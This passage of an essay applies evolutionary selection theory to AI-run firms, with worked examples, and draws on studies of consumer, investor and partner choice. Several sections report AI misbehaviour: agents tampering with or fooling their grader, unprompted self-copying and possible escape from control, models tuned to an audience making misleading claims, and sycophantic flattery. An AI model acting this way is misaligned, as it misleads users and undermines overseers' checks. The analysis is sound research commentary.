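Here *z* is a firm's score on some trait, and *w* is its growth factor, meaning its size at the end of the period divided by its size at the start. A bar over a letter and E both mean an average across firms, weighted by each firm's market share at the start. Δ*z* is the change in a firm's score.

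The selection term, Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*, is positive when firms with more of the trait grow faster than firms with less. It includes growth and, if a copy counts as part of the firm it came from, faithful copying. The within-firm term, E(*w* × Δ*z*) / *w̄*, covers changes in the trait when managers change a policy, developers update a model, or firms imitate their rivals. A fork contributes to both terms because it adds to its parent's size and changes the trait.

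Suppose that two AI-run shops, A and B, each have half of a market. A tells customers about a product's faults 80 percent of the time and B does so 40 percent of the time, so average candour is 0.60. Customers like candour. Over a year A grows by half (*w* = 1.5), while B shrinks by a tenth (*w* = 0.9), which makes *w̄* equal to 1.2. If neither shop changes its behaviour, only the selection term matters:

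- The average of *w* × *z* is (1.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) / 2 = 0.78.
- The covariance is 0.78 − 1.2 × 0.60 = 0.06.
- The selection term is 0.06 / 1.2 = 0.05.

Average candour rises to 0.65, because A now has 62.5 percent of the market.

But suppose that during the same year, A's manager finds that keeping quiet about some faults raises profit, and A's candour falls from 80 to 72 percent. The within-firm term is then 0.625 × (−0.08) = −0.05. Average candour starts and ends the year at 0.60, even though customers favoured the candid shop as strongly as before.

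Suppose instead that the shops grow equally fast, but B copies some of A's habits and raises its candour from 40 to 50 percent. The selection term is zero and the within-firm term is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, so the average again reaches 0.65.

The equation holds whatever happens, so it cannot predict which term will be larger. A positive selection term also does not prove that customers wanted the trait. A might have been candid but grown because it was cheap.

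### Why redesign outruns selection

If A and B kept growing at the rates in the example, without changing their behaviour, average candour would reach about 0.77 after five years. It could never pass 0.80, because selection between these shops only shifts business from one to the other. If B copied A's instructions, and those were the source of A's candour, the average could reach 0.80 immediately. A redesign could raise either shop's candour to 0.90, a level neither had reached before.

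Once B has copied A, customers can no longer choose between them on candour. But customers may be why B copied A. A firm can respond to the threat of losing business before it loses any, as cleaner fish do when they treat mobile clients better. Customers might therefore have a lot of influence even in a market where firms rarely fail.

Imitation is less faithful than copying. A's new branch gets A's instructions, while B usually sees only how A behaves. B may pick up the frank tone and admit small faults but not large ones. Boudry and Friederich note that companies often release products that recombine features of earlier ones, including other companies', despite patents and trade secrets. The more lineages mix in this way, the less natural selection can explain about them. Bacterial lineages also mix when bacteria take up genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria. Open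 Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a proposal that a language model could go further by predicting which functions it needs and then finding code that provides them.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare these routes in a mathematical model. Each lineage divides its members between two actions, and in any generation only one action allows those who take it to reproduce. If an action succeeds with probability *p*, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a proportion *p* of its members take it. If the actual proportion is *f*, the expected growth lost per generation, measured in logarithms, is

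*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

With *p* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.5, for example, the lineage's typical growth factor is about 18 percent smaller than it could be. Lo and Zhao suppose that *p* suddenly changes and ask how quickly the population recovers the lost growth. With selection alone, recovery can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. If individuals can learn and pass on what they have learned, the recovery time no longer depends on how rare that behaviour was at the start. Recovery is faster still if they can also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. This ranking holds only when learning is effective enough.

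This speed is a drawback if the test measures the wrong thing, because generating more variants then takes the population to the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection on actual results can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. Similarly, an AI manager that tuned its shop to a customer-satisfaction score might learn to raise the score without improving the service. The loss of customers after bad experiences would be a slower check, but it would not depend on the score.

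### Breeding and blind selection

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would make AI systems selfish, because natural selection usually favours selfishness. He thought AI systems would meet the usual conditions of variation, selection and inheritance.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development could meet these conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and many breeds are meek and obedient. In their view, control over reproduction is what matters. A population is domesticated if people decide which individuals reproduce, and it goes feral if it escapes that control. People still decide which AI systems to develop, release and discard, so they consider these systems domesticated. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, because people may select for dangerous traits, as some breeders do with fighting dogs and an army might do with lethal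 AI systems.

Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition need not change this, and their best example is aviation. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying has become much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the costly settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They also credit regulation and better engineering, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from passengers' choices. Passengers also hear about crashes, but a shop's customers may never find out that it misled them.

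In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, published a more worried account in the journal *PNAS*. Their abstract, available in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. They warn that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

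The three researchers also doubt that breeding AI would stay safe. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that farmers have bred animals and plants for traits that don't affect people's ability to control them, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape. Imperfect control adds to the danger because it favours systems that can get around it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The researchers want people to keep absolute, centralised control over AI reproduction.

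Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. *PNAS* published a shorter version of his argument in July, with a response. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, which may not reveal rare, catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and that this could allow uncontrolled evolution.

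Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always judged by outward traits, and bred dogs for millennia without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a breeder who misjudged a dog risked much less than a society that misjudges a very capable AI system. Boudry himself supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides disagree mainly about how close the danger is.

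### Many choosers and no breeder

A firm chosen by customers is hard to place in either scenario. Müller and his colleagues touched on this problem when they objected that AI systems often have many selectors, including users, hobbyists and competitors, which they thought looked "less like husbandry and more like ecology". In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that most domestication happened this way. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the decisions of thousands of people without a central programme, and many of those people had no plan to change anything. He adds that varied tastes make AI systems less likely to all end up the same.

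Customers resemble those early farmers, except that a breeder also decides which animals reproduce, while customers only judge the firms. Whoever runs or finances a firm decides whether to open another branch, and customers' money makes this possible. If an AI system ran the firm and could reinvest its profits, no person would have to make that decision. Boudry and Friederich note that people often regard cats as incompletely domesticated because most cats choose their own mates. AI-run firms could be in a similar position, relying on people for income but multiplying on their own.

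This weakens one of Boudry's reassurances. He argues that current language models do not really deceive, since a model's future propagation doesn't depend on whether it succeeds in deceiving anyone. But a competing firm's propagation can depend on deceiving customers. If misleading them is profitable, the firm that does it grows, opens branches and attracts imitators. When markets produce something harmful, such as cigarettes designed to be addictive, Boudry blames human intentions like profit-making rather than blind evolution. But in an AI-run firm, the human intention might be only one line in the instructions telling the agent to make a profit.

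*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses another model to examine which kinds of human choices would favour helpful AI systems. In the model, AI systems of the same lineage share infrastructure, so they can all fail at once, and people then help to restore them. "Aligned" systems use some of their resources to serve people, while "self-directed" ones use everything to copy themselves. If the service benefits people in general, and people then support all AI systems alike, the aligned systems have fewer resources for copying themselves and gain no advantage in return. They can gain an advantage if people preferentially restore the systems that helped them.

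When restoration is the only support people provide, alignment dies out if people choose what to restore too inaccurately, or if AI lineages become too good at restoring themselves. Choosing carefully also takes effort, so Bostrom's free-rider problem returns, and selection can favour people who leave the choosing to others. The model implies that customers would select for good AI-run firms only if they could tell them from bad ones and spent accordingly.

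In the same model, however, strong penalties combined with imperfect evaluation can favour systems that only appear to comply. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Those agents had not evolved to do this, but their behaviour shows how a capable system might respond to a chooser it can fool.

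Rana and Singh (2026) write in a *PNAS* letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, that the line between breeder and ecosystem will be difficult to govern without measurable thresholds. For AI-run firms, one could measure how much of their revenue comes from people who are free to buy elsewhere, and how often a person has to approve a new branch. Andon Labs' shops are still close to the breeder end, because the company signs the leases and employs the staff. A firm that sold mainly to other AI-run firms and paid for new branches from its own profits would be near the ecosystem end, even if it broke no laws and its AI never escaped the computers it was meant to run on.

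## What customers, investors and allies reward

If an attractive trait costs a firm money, choosers can preserve it only by directing enough spending toward the firms that have it. Suppose that candour about product faults costs an AI-run firm 3 percentage points of growth a year. Suppose also that it would bring the firm 10 points of extra growth if all spending came from people who favour candour, and nothing if none did. These numbers are invented for illustration. If people who favour candour direct a share *s* of all spending, candour changes the firm's yearly growth by

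10*s* − 3

percentage points. This is positive only when *s* is above 0.3, so candour spreads only if the people who favour it direct more than 30 percent of spending. At 40 percent, a candid firm grows one point a year faster than an otherwise identical rival, and after fifty years it is about 1.6 times the rival's size. At 20 percent it grows one point slower and ends up at about 0.6 times the rival's size.

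The threshold share of spending is the growth a trait takes away divided by the growth that full support would add. A trait that reduced growth by only 1 point would need 10 percent of spending behind it. If people liked candour only mildly, so that full support added 4 points, the threshold would be 75 percent, and below 3 points no share would be enough. Other buyers may also dislike the trait. If they would reduce growth by 2 points when they controlled all the spending, the people who favour candour would need to control about 42 percent.

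The threshold depends on buying power, so a rich minority could pass it while a poor majority fell short. The example also assumes that buyers know which firms are candid.

### What shoppers pay for

Ethical products have plenty of support in surveys. Over 75 percent of American coffee buyers in a 2006 survey said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee, about 16 percent of the average price. Fair Trade guarantees farmers a minimum price and bars them from using forced or child labour. But people like to give answers that make them look good, so Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, tested what shoppers did with their own money.

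Two experiments in 26 American supermarkets in 2008 and 2009 used the stores' two best-selling Fair Trade coffees sold loose from bins. In the first, half of the stores put a Fair Trade label on the bins, and the other half used a similar label with only the brand name. After four weeks the stores swapped labels. This made it possible to compare each store's sales under both labels, and the brand label showed whether any new label would have raised sales.

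The Fair Trade label raised sales of the two coffees by about 10 percent when their prices were unchanged. Some of this increase probably came from buyers switching from other coffees, since sales of the closest substitute for one of the labeled coffees fell by about 9 percent.

In the second experiment, the stores raised the price of both coffees by $1 a pound and put up a label linking the increase to Fair Trade. Sales of the more expensive coffee, a French roast, held steady when its price rose from $11.99 to $12.99. Its estimated price elasticity, the percentage change in sales for each 1 percent rise in price, was 0.28. The estimate is imprecise, with a 90 percent confidence interval from about −1.5 to 2.1, but past promotions suggest an elasticity of around −4 for unlabelled coffee.

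Sales of the cheaper coffee, a blend, fell by more than 30 percent when its price rose from $10.99 to $11.99, an elasticity of −3.3. Many of its buyers seem to have moved to the only coffee that still cost $10.99. Sales of the two Fair Trade coffees together fell by about 17 percent.

Hainmueller and his colleagues could not follow individual customers, so they don't know much about who was willing to pay. But *Socially Conscious Consumer*, by Hainmueller and Hiscox, reports a similar split among clothes shoppers. In 111 Banana Republic factory stores, labels about fair labour standards raised sales of a more expensive women's item by 14 percent and had no discernible effect on cheaper items.

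The share of spending behind a trait therefore seems to shrink as the trait gets more expensive, and it shrinks fastest among people shopping for a low price. This would make cheap traits much easier to preserve than costly ones. Large American retailers have typically charged no more for Fair Trade coffee than for similar coffee, because certification can add so little to the final cost that they can absorb it. A polite manner may likewise cost an AI-run shop almost nothing, while refusing a profitable line of business could cost it a lot.

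Economists also distinguish traits by when a customer can observe them. A shopper can check "search" attributes, such as price, before buying, and "experience" attributes, such as taste, afterwards. "Credence" attributes, such as how a farmer was paid, stay hidden even after the purchase. An AI-run firm's wit is an experience attribute, and customers can leave if the firm bores them. The firm's treatment of suppliers is a credence attribute, so a firm that treats suppliers badly can make the same claims as one that treats them well. A trustworthy certifier can turn a credence attribute into a search attribute, which is how Fair Trade works.

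### The move to Claude in 2026

In February and March 2026, some people switched AI providers because of how a company had behaved toward a third party. Anthropic had refused to loosen its safeguards on military use of Claude. *Anthropic’s Claude is suddenly the most popular iPhone app following Pentagon feud* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk on 27 February and that President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using its products. Late that day OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its own deal with the Pentagon. People run both companies, but their customers faced the kind of choice that customers of AI-run firms might face.

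Users reacted quickly. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 percent on Saturday 28 February from the day before. Claude's US downloads rose by 37 percent on the Friday and by a further 51 percent on the Saturday, when ChatGPT's fell by 13 percent. Parallaxa's *Claude Surges Past ChatGPT in Downloads After Anthropic's Pentagon Standoff* cites estimates from Appfigures, another tracking company, that Americans downloaded Claude about 149,000 times on 2 March and ChatGPT about 124,000 times.

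Downloads overstate the change because they mostly count new users, and many people already had ChatGPT on their phones. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13 percent on the Saturday and 5 percent on the Sunday, but this left them only 2 percent below the previous week. Lee also notes that ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's.

People who uninstall an app may still keep their subscription, and there is little reliable evidence on cancellations. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT claimed early on that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. But according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*, this number included people who had cancelled, shared a boycott message or registered on the campaign's website. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI had more than 50 million subscribers at the end of February. Even if all 1.5 million people had cancelled subscriptions,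 OpenAI would have lost at most about 3 percent of its subscribers.

Claude kept growing after news coverage of the dispute faded. At the end of May, Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market at 46.4 percent, down from more than half at the start of the year, with Google's Gemini at 27.7 percent and Claude at 10.3 percent (Pearl, 2026, *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*). ChatGPT was still growing, but it lost share because its rivals grew faster. It had over 1.1 billion monthly users, compared with about 245 million for Claude (The Indian Express, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*).

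Whether the dispute caused the lasting part of the shift is much less clear. Anthropic had run Super Bowl ads mocking OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT, and Claude had entered the App Store's top ten by 13 February, two weeks before the dispute peaked. Newsmax's *Claude Tops ChatGPT in Apple App Store* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying its paid subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year, which was also well before the peak. Gemini gained share too, although Google was not involved in the dispute. The dispute clearly influenced some people's choices for several days, and it may have introduced Claude to many who later stayed for other reasons. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) rightly called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear.

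Changing provider was also easy. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey of 170 active users, who had used an average of 2.8 AI assistants. The respondents were unusually interested in technology, so the average is probably lower in the general population. Of the 14 who had switched to Claude as their main assistant, 11 came from ChatGPT. People who use several assistants can reward one company without giving up another, which makes it easier for them to choose on moral grounds but also makes that choice a weaker punishment.

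Few of these customers could inspect Anthropic's safeguards. They reacted to a public refusal that had cost the company a contract, which is harder to fake than a statement of values. But the refusal was only a rough guide to the company's conduct. Pearl thinks Anthropic's reputation was probably somewhat unearned, and notes that the company had never objected to military use as such. The Pentagon was also choosing a partner, and by withdrawing the contract it penalized the trait that some customers were rewarding.

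### When investors stay away

Investors who dislike a firm can refuse to hold its shares. This does not take money directly out of the firm, because each share they sell goes to another investor. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The impact of impact investing*, examine the indirect effect, which works as follows:

1. The investors who sell need someone else to buy, so the share price has to fall.
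2. At the lower price, each dollar invested buys a larger claim on the firm's future profits, so buyers expect a higher return.
3. The firm has to offer new investors the same higher return, which raises its cost of capital.
4. Some projects that would have been worthwhile at the old cost no longer are, so the firm invests less and grows more slowly.

Berk and van Binsbergen approximate the rise in the cost of capital as a function of the share of capital that socially conscious investors own, the share of the economy that they avoid, and the correlation between the avoided firms' returns and those of the rest of the stock market.

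A simplified model, not their exact formula, shows how the three quantities interact. Let *a* be the share of capital whose owners avoid certain firms, *d* the avoided firms' share of the stock market, *r* the correlation between the returns of the avoided firms and the others, and *p* the extra return investors expect from shares over a safe asset. Assume that both groups of firms are equally risky, and that all investors are equally averse to risk and keep all their money in shares.

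The remaining investors own 1 − *a* of the capital and have to hold all the avoided shares. Those shares therefore rise from *d* to *d*/(1 − *a*) of their portfolios, an increase of *da*/(1 − *a*), and their holdings of other shares fall by the same amount. This imbalance adds risk only insofar as the two groups of shares move differently, which is why 1 − *r* matters. If *r* is fairly close to 1, the return that investors require from avoided firms rises, relative to what they require from other firms, by roughly

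2*p* × (1 − *r*) × *d* × *a*/(1 − *a*)

Suppose that owners of 10 percent of capital avoid 20 percent of the market, the correlation is 0.9, and *p* is 6 percent. The relative cost of capital then rises by about 0.027 percentage points, so a firm with $100 million of outside capital would have to earn about $27,000 more a year.

The effect grows slowly at first and then steeply as the avoiders' share of capital rises. In the same example, it would be nine times as large if they owned half of all capital, because *a*/(1 − *a*) would rise from one ninth to one. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) quotes Berk and van Binsbergen making the same point. When only a small minority of shareholders is left to hold the avoided shares, their portfolios become much less diversified, and the price has to fall further.

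Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate is smaller than the one in the example. In the Stanford GSB interview *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, one of them puts the predicted rise in the cost of capital at 0.35 basis points, or $3,500 a year on $100 million. Even with a trade group's figure for socially conscious capital, which he considers almost certainly too high, the predicted rise is only 8 basis points, or $80,000. The effect is small mainly because the returns on "green" and "dirty" shares are so closely correlated. Van Binsbergen explains in Knowledge at Wharton's *Engagement Better Than Divestment for Dirty Companies* that some investors will therefore hold more of the dirty ones for almost no extra return. Berk and van Binsbergen also looked at firms whose social or environmental status had changed and could not detect any effect on their cost of capital.

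*The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) found that institutions that have to worry about public disapproval, such as pension funds, held fewer shares in American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies than in comparable companies. From 1965 to 2006, the shares returned about 0.29 percentage points a month more than comparable shares. Without tobacco, the difference was 0.21 points a month, or about 2.5 points a year. Investors also valued these companies about 15 to 20 percent lower, relative to measures such as the book value of their assets, than other companies with similar characteristics.

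If moral avoidance caused this whole difference, a firm with $100 million of outside capital would have to earn an extra $2.5 million a year, roughly 700 times Berk and van Binsbergen's main estimate. But Hong and Kacperczyk give other possible reasons for the high returns. Investors would want compensation for these companies' greater risk of lawsuits, and tobacco and gambling companies may have been lucky during the period. They also cite a study of the shareholder boycott of South Africa under apartheid, which found little discernible effect on the value of companies that operated there.

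The two findings may also differ because their methods do. Comparing a firm before and after its status changes removes lasting differences between industries, so it should isolate the effect of avoidance better than comparing brewers with other companies. But this method could miss a stigma that built up over decades. For large public firms, the effect of avoidance alone is probably much closer to Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate, though the sin stocks are a reason not to assume it is always negligible.

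A new AI-run firm could be more exposed to investors' choices. It has no established shareholders and may need money from a few people who understand its business. If most of them refuse, there may be nobody to replace them. Once the firm can pay for its own expansion, investors lose most of this influence.

Investors who already own shares can also vote. Berk and van Binsbergen point out that when a socially conscious investor sells, someone else gets the votes, and they recommend that such investors buy shares and use their rights of control. In an AI-run firm, shareholders with enough votes might be able to change the instructions that the AI system follows. They would then be altering a trait directly instead of waiting for firms with a better one to grow. But they would have to put money into firms they dislike and would face Bostrom's free-rider problem.

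### Partners who need to trust

The economist Robert Frank's 1996 paper, *Can Socially Responsible Firms Survive in a Competitive Environment?*, argues that firms that bear the cost of behaving well can survive because good conduct also attracts workers, customers and business partners, some of whom simply prefer to deal with such firms. When Frank surveyed students about pairs of similar jobs, they wanted considerably more pay to write advertisements for a cigarette brand than for the American Cancer Society. A responsible firm may therefore be able to hire equally good people for less.

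His more important argument concerns what he calls commitment problems, which arise when two parties could both gain from a deal but one could later profit by cheating. A firm that others can recognise as honest gets deals that a merely selfish firm cannot, because nobody would believe the selfish firm's promises.

Suppose that a supplier has to spend $1 million on equipment that is useful only for making parts for one AI-run firm. The firm promises to pay $1.2 million. Once the supplier has bought the equipment, however, the firm could refuse to pay more than $300,000, and the supplier would have to accept this or get nothing. If *q* is the probability that the firm keeps its promise, the supplier expects to break even when

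1.2*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 1

This gives a *q* of about 0.78. A firm the supplier trusts less than this does not get the deal at this price. If the supplier put the chance at 50 percent, the firm would have to promise $1.7 million, while a firm the supplier trusted completely could offer just over $1 million. Honesty thus lowers a firm's costs even if the supplier doesn't value honesty for its own sake.

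Unlike an ethical shopper, a supplier that cares only about profit would still prefer an honest partner, because honesty makes its investment safer. This would be true even if an AI ran the supplier. Trustworthiness toward allies may therefore survive even if people direct very little of the spending. The argument applies much less to humour, warmth and kindness to strangers, because they don't protect the supplier's investment.

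Two parts of Frank's case are probably weaker for AI-run firms. Such firms employ fewer people, so they would save less from workers who accept lower pay to do something they believe in. Frank's argument also requires partners to tell honest firms from imitators better than chance, and an AI system can easily produce an honest tone. An AI-run firm might instead let an ally, such as a supplier, inspect its instructions. Human managers cannot offer the same access to their intentions. The supplier would still have to check that the firm actually used those instructions and would not change them after the supplier had bought equipment for the partnership.

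In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), Yaomin Jiang and colleagues tested whether people can recognise good AI partners. In three experiments with 975 participants in total, people communicated with human and AI candidates and then chose among them. The AI candidates, which ran on a large language model, treated their partners better than the human candidates did, and their messages differed measurably from human ones.

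Without labels showing which candidates were human and which were AI, people did not choose the AI candidates more often. They attributed some of the AI candidates' behaviour to humans and vice versa, so the AI candidates did not earn a better reputation by treating people well. With labels, people at first chose AI candidates less often. But the labels let them learn how each type behaved, and the AI candidates gradually outcompeted the humans over repeated rounds.

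Better behaviour was therefore not enough. In terms of the threshold, a firm can spend heavily on a trait and still gain nothing if choosers credit it to the wrong partner. The experiments also suggest that experience can overcome an initial prejudice against AI, at least when people meet enough candidates and see the results quickly.

The labels identified types of candidate rather than individuals, and this was enough because the AI candidates behaved alike. A market of AI-run firms would be more varied. If customers learned only that "AI firms are generous", a stingy AI-run firm could benefit from its rivals' reputation. Names that firms cannot easily discard would work better, since customers could then choose or avoid each firm based on how it had treated them.

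### How the three channels compare

| Channel | Strength | Speed | Traits choosers can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | About 10 percent more sales for an ethical label at an unchanged price; much less support from bargain hunters when it costs extra | Days after a public dispute, weeks for a label | Price and the firm's manner, plus whatever certifiers or journalists reveal |
| Investors | Between almost nothing and about 2.5 points a year on the cost of capital, probably nearer the low end for large public firms | Usually slow, though a successful shareholder vote could change a firm quickly | Industry, legal risks and published conduct; more if they can question managers |
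| Allies | Decisive for deals that depend on trust, but without a good general estimate | Slow, because trust takes repeated dealings | Payment, kept promises and conduct when cheating would be profitable |

Customers, investors and allies can reward different traits in the same firm. Customers' choices can sustain a pleasant manner because customers experience it themselves, but investors have little reason to care about it unless it raises profit. A supplier is well placed to notice when a firm breaks its promises. If it warns other suppliers, the firm may have to pay more for parts even while its customers remain satisfied.

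The customers who moved to Claude within days were responding to headlines, and a misleading headline could have moved them just as quickly. Allies take longer to judge a firm but have more evidence when they do. But their judgement may come too late if the firm grows by copying itself, because the firm could open many branches before its first suppliers learn how it behaves when keeping a promise becomes expensive.

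None of the three channels gives outsiders much protection. When a delivery firm's vehicles make a neighbourhood dangerous, the harm to neighbours affects the firm's growth only if its customers, investors or allies find out and care enough to go elsewhere.

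## Traits that win choosers without serving them

A pleasant manner can attract customers without doing them any good, and their choices can still sustain it. Biologists call it sensory exploitation when an animal attracts choosers by appealing to a sensory bias they already have.

### A preference older than the trait

The túngara frog's chuck seems to work this way. Ryan and his colleague Rand added chucks to the whines of a related species whose males never chuck, and *Development of Communication Behaviour* reports that females of that species preferred the altered calls. If females had evolved to like chucks because chucks reveal good mates, these females should not have cared about them.

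The most likely explanation is that the frogs' common ancestor already had the preference, and túngara males later evolved a sound that exploited it. Biologists can't test the ancestor, so they have to infer its preferences from living relatives, as *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches* points out. The paper also gives an example in which the origin of the bias is clearer. Female guppies like red fruit and are also drawn to males' red spots, although choosing a red male doesn't get them any fruit.

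The frogs' preference is also easy to trigger artificially. A natural chuck adds high-frequency sound to the call, but according to *Neural Activity Patterns in Response to Interspecific and Intraspecific Variation*, an artificial chuck with only lower frequencies can have the same effect.

Ryan describes experiments with a robotic frog in which females liked a display that no frog produces in nature. A chuck that comes too long after the whine adds nothing to the call's appeal, and a vocal sac that inflates only after the call makes it less attractive. But if the sac inflates between the whine and the late chuck, females like the display as much as a normal call.

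These experiments show that chucks could have spread without carrying any information about a male, though they may still carry some. A female who likes chucks may lose nothing by it. But if she does choose badly, she has little chance to find out, because neither parent cares for the eggs after the pair builds a foam nest.

### What choosers would endorse

Selection by choosers favours whatever traits get a firm chosen, which may differ from the traits choosers would endorse if they knew the results. A sale adds the same amount to a firm's growth whether the customer is delighted or will regret it, at least until the regretful customer stops buying. Both sales therefore count equally in the selection term of the Price equation.

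A trait can attract people by triggering a response they already have and still be good for them. Someone who stays with an AI-run firm because it is funny would probably still stay after learning everything about it, but someone who stays because it praises all their plans might not, especially if they have just lost their savings on one of those plans.

Firms can also look for such responses much faster than frogs can, because a male frog inherits his call, while an AI-run firm can test thousands of sales pitches and keep the ones that sell. Nobody has to intend to deceive, or even know why the winning pitch worked.

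### Models tuned to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran a small version of this search. They used two language models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and gave them three jobs: selling products, campaigning for political candidates and posting about the news. Each message had to rest on a real product description, candidate's biography or news article. The training went as follows:

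1. The model wrote two versions of a message, with some reasoning before each.
2. Twenty simulated people commented on the two versions and chose one. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played all twenty, with a different character for each.
3. El and Zou trained the model on the version that the majority preferred and discarded the other.
4. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

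Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new texts per job. GPT-4o checked the messages for misleading claims. With text feedback, the results were:

| Job and model | Contests won against the untrained version | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
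| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, a material not mentioned in the product description. Both models also produced more populist campaign rhetoric and more posts that encouraged harmful behaviour.

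Llama's misleading sales pitches increased by 14 percent, but this was only about three more pitches in 1,024. Qwen's misleading posts rose much more, from about 17 to 49. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so competing for an audience does not always favour deception.

Misleading claims probably explain only a minority of the extra appeal. After training, Llama won 55.9 percent of its sales contests, 5.9 points more than half, and GPT-4o flagged 2.6 percent of its pitches as misleading. Even if every flagged pitch won only because it was misleading, those pitches would account for less than half of the gain. GPT-4o could have missed some, although people who checked 20 of its verdicts on sales pitches agreed with 18. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more contests.

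Deception in the sales task therefore looks more like a by-product that the audience failed to punish than the main reason pitches won. This is only mildly reassuring, because a firm that copies a successful pitch will also copy its false claims.

The results also depended on how El and Zou simulated the audience. When they described audience members by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, sales pitches still became more misleading and campaign messages more populist. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

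El and Zou tested one of the tasks, writing product descriptions, with real people. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama's descriptions 520 times, or 56 percent, close to the simulated result. Tuning a model on simulated customers can thus make it more persuasive to real ones. Simulated customers are also more realistic where software does the buying. However, neither the real nor the simulated customers received a product, so none could discover that the case wasn't silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to penalise fabricated claims.

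### Flattery that users reward

AI developers call a model sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such model, an update to GPT-4o that the company released in late April 2025. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

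OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers on several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

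Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the version based on the users' response. Users had favoured sycophancy twice, first through the ratings used in training and then in the trial.

VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints that ChatGPT praised virtually any idea, including destructive ones. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

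This removed the excess but not the underlying tendency. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was an industry-wide problem and that fully fixing it would require substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 widely used models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a conflict. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

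In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering chatbot or one that disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about a point higher on a seven-point scale for being in the right, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9 percent higher for quality and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. Participants often described flattering models as objective or fair.

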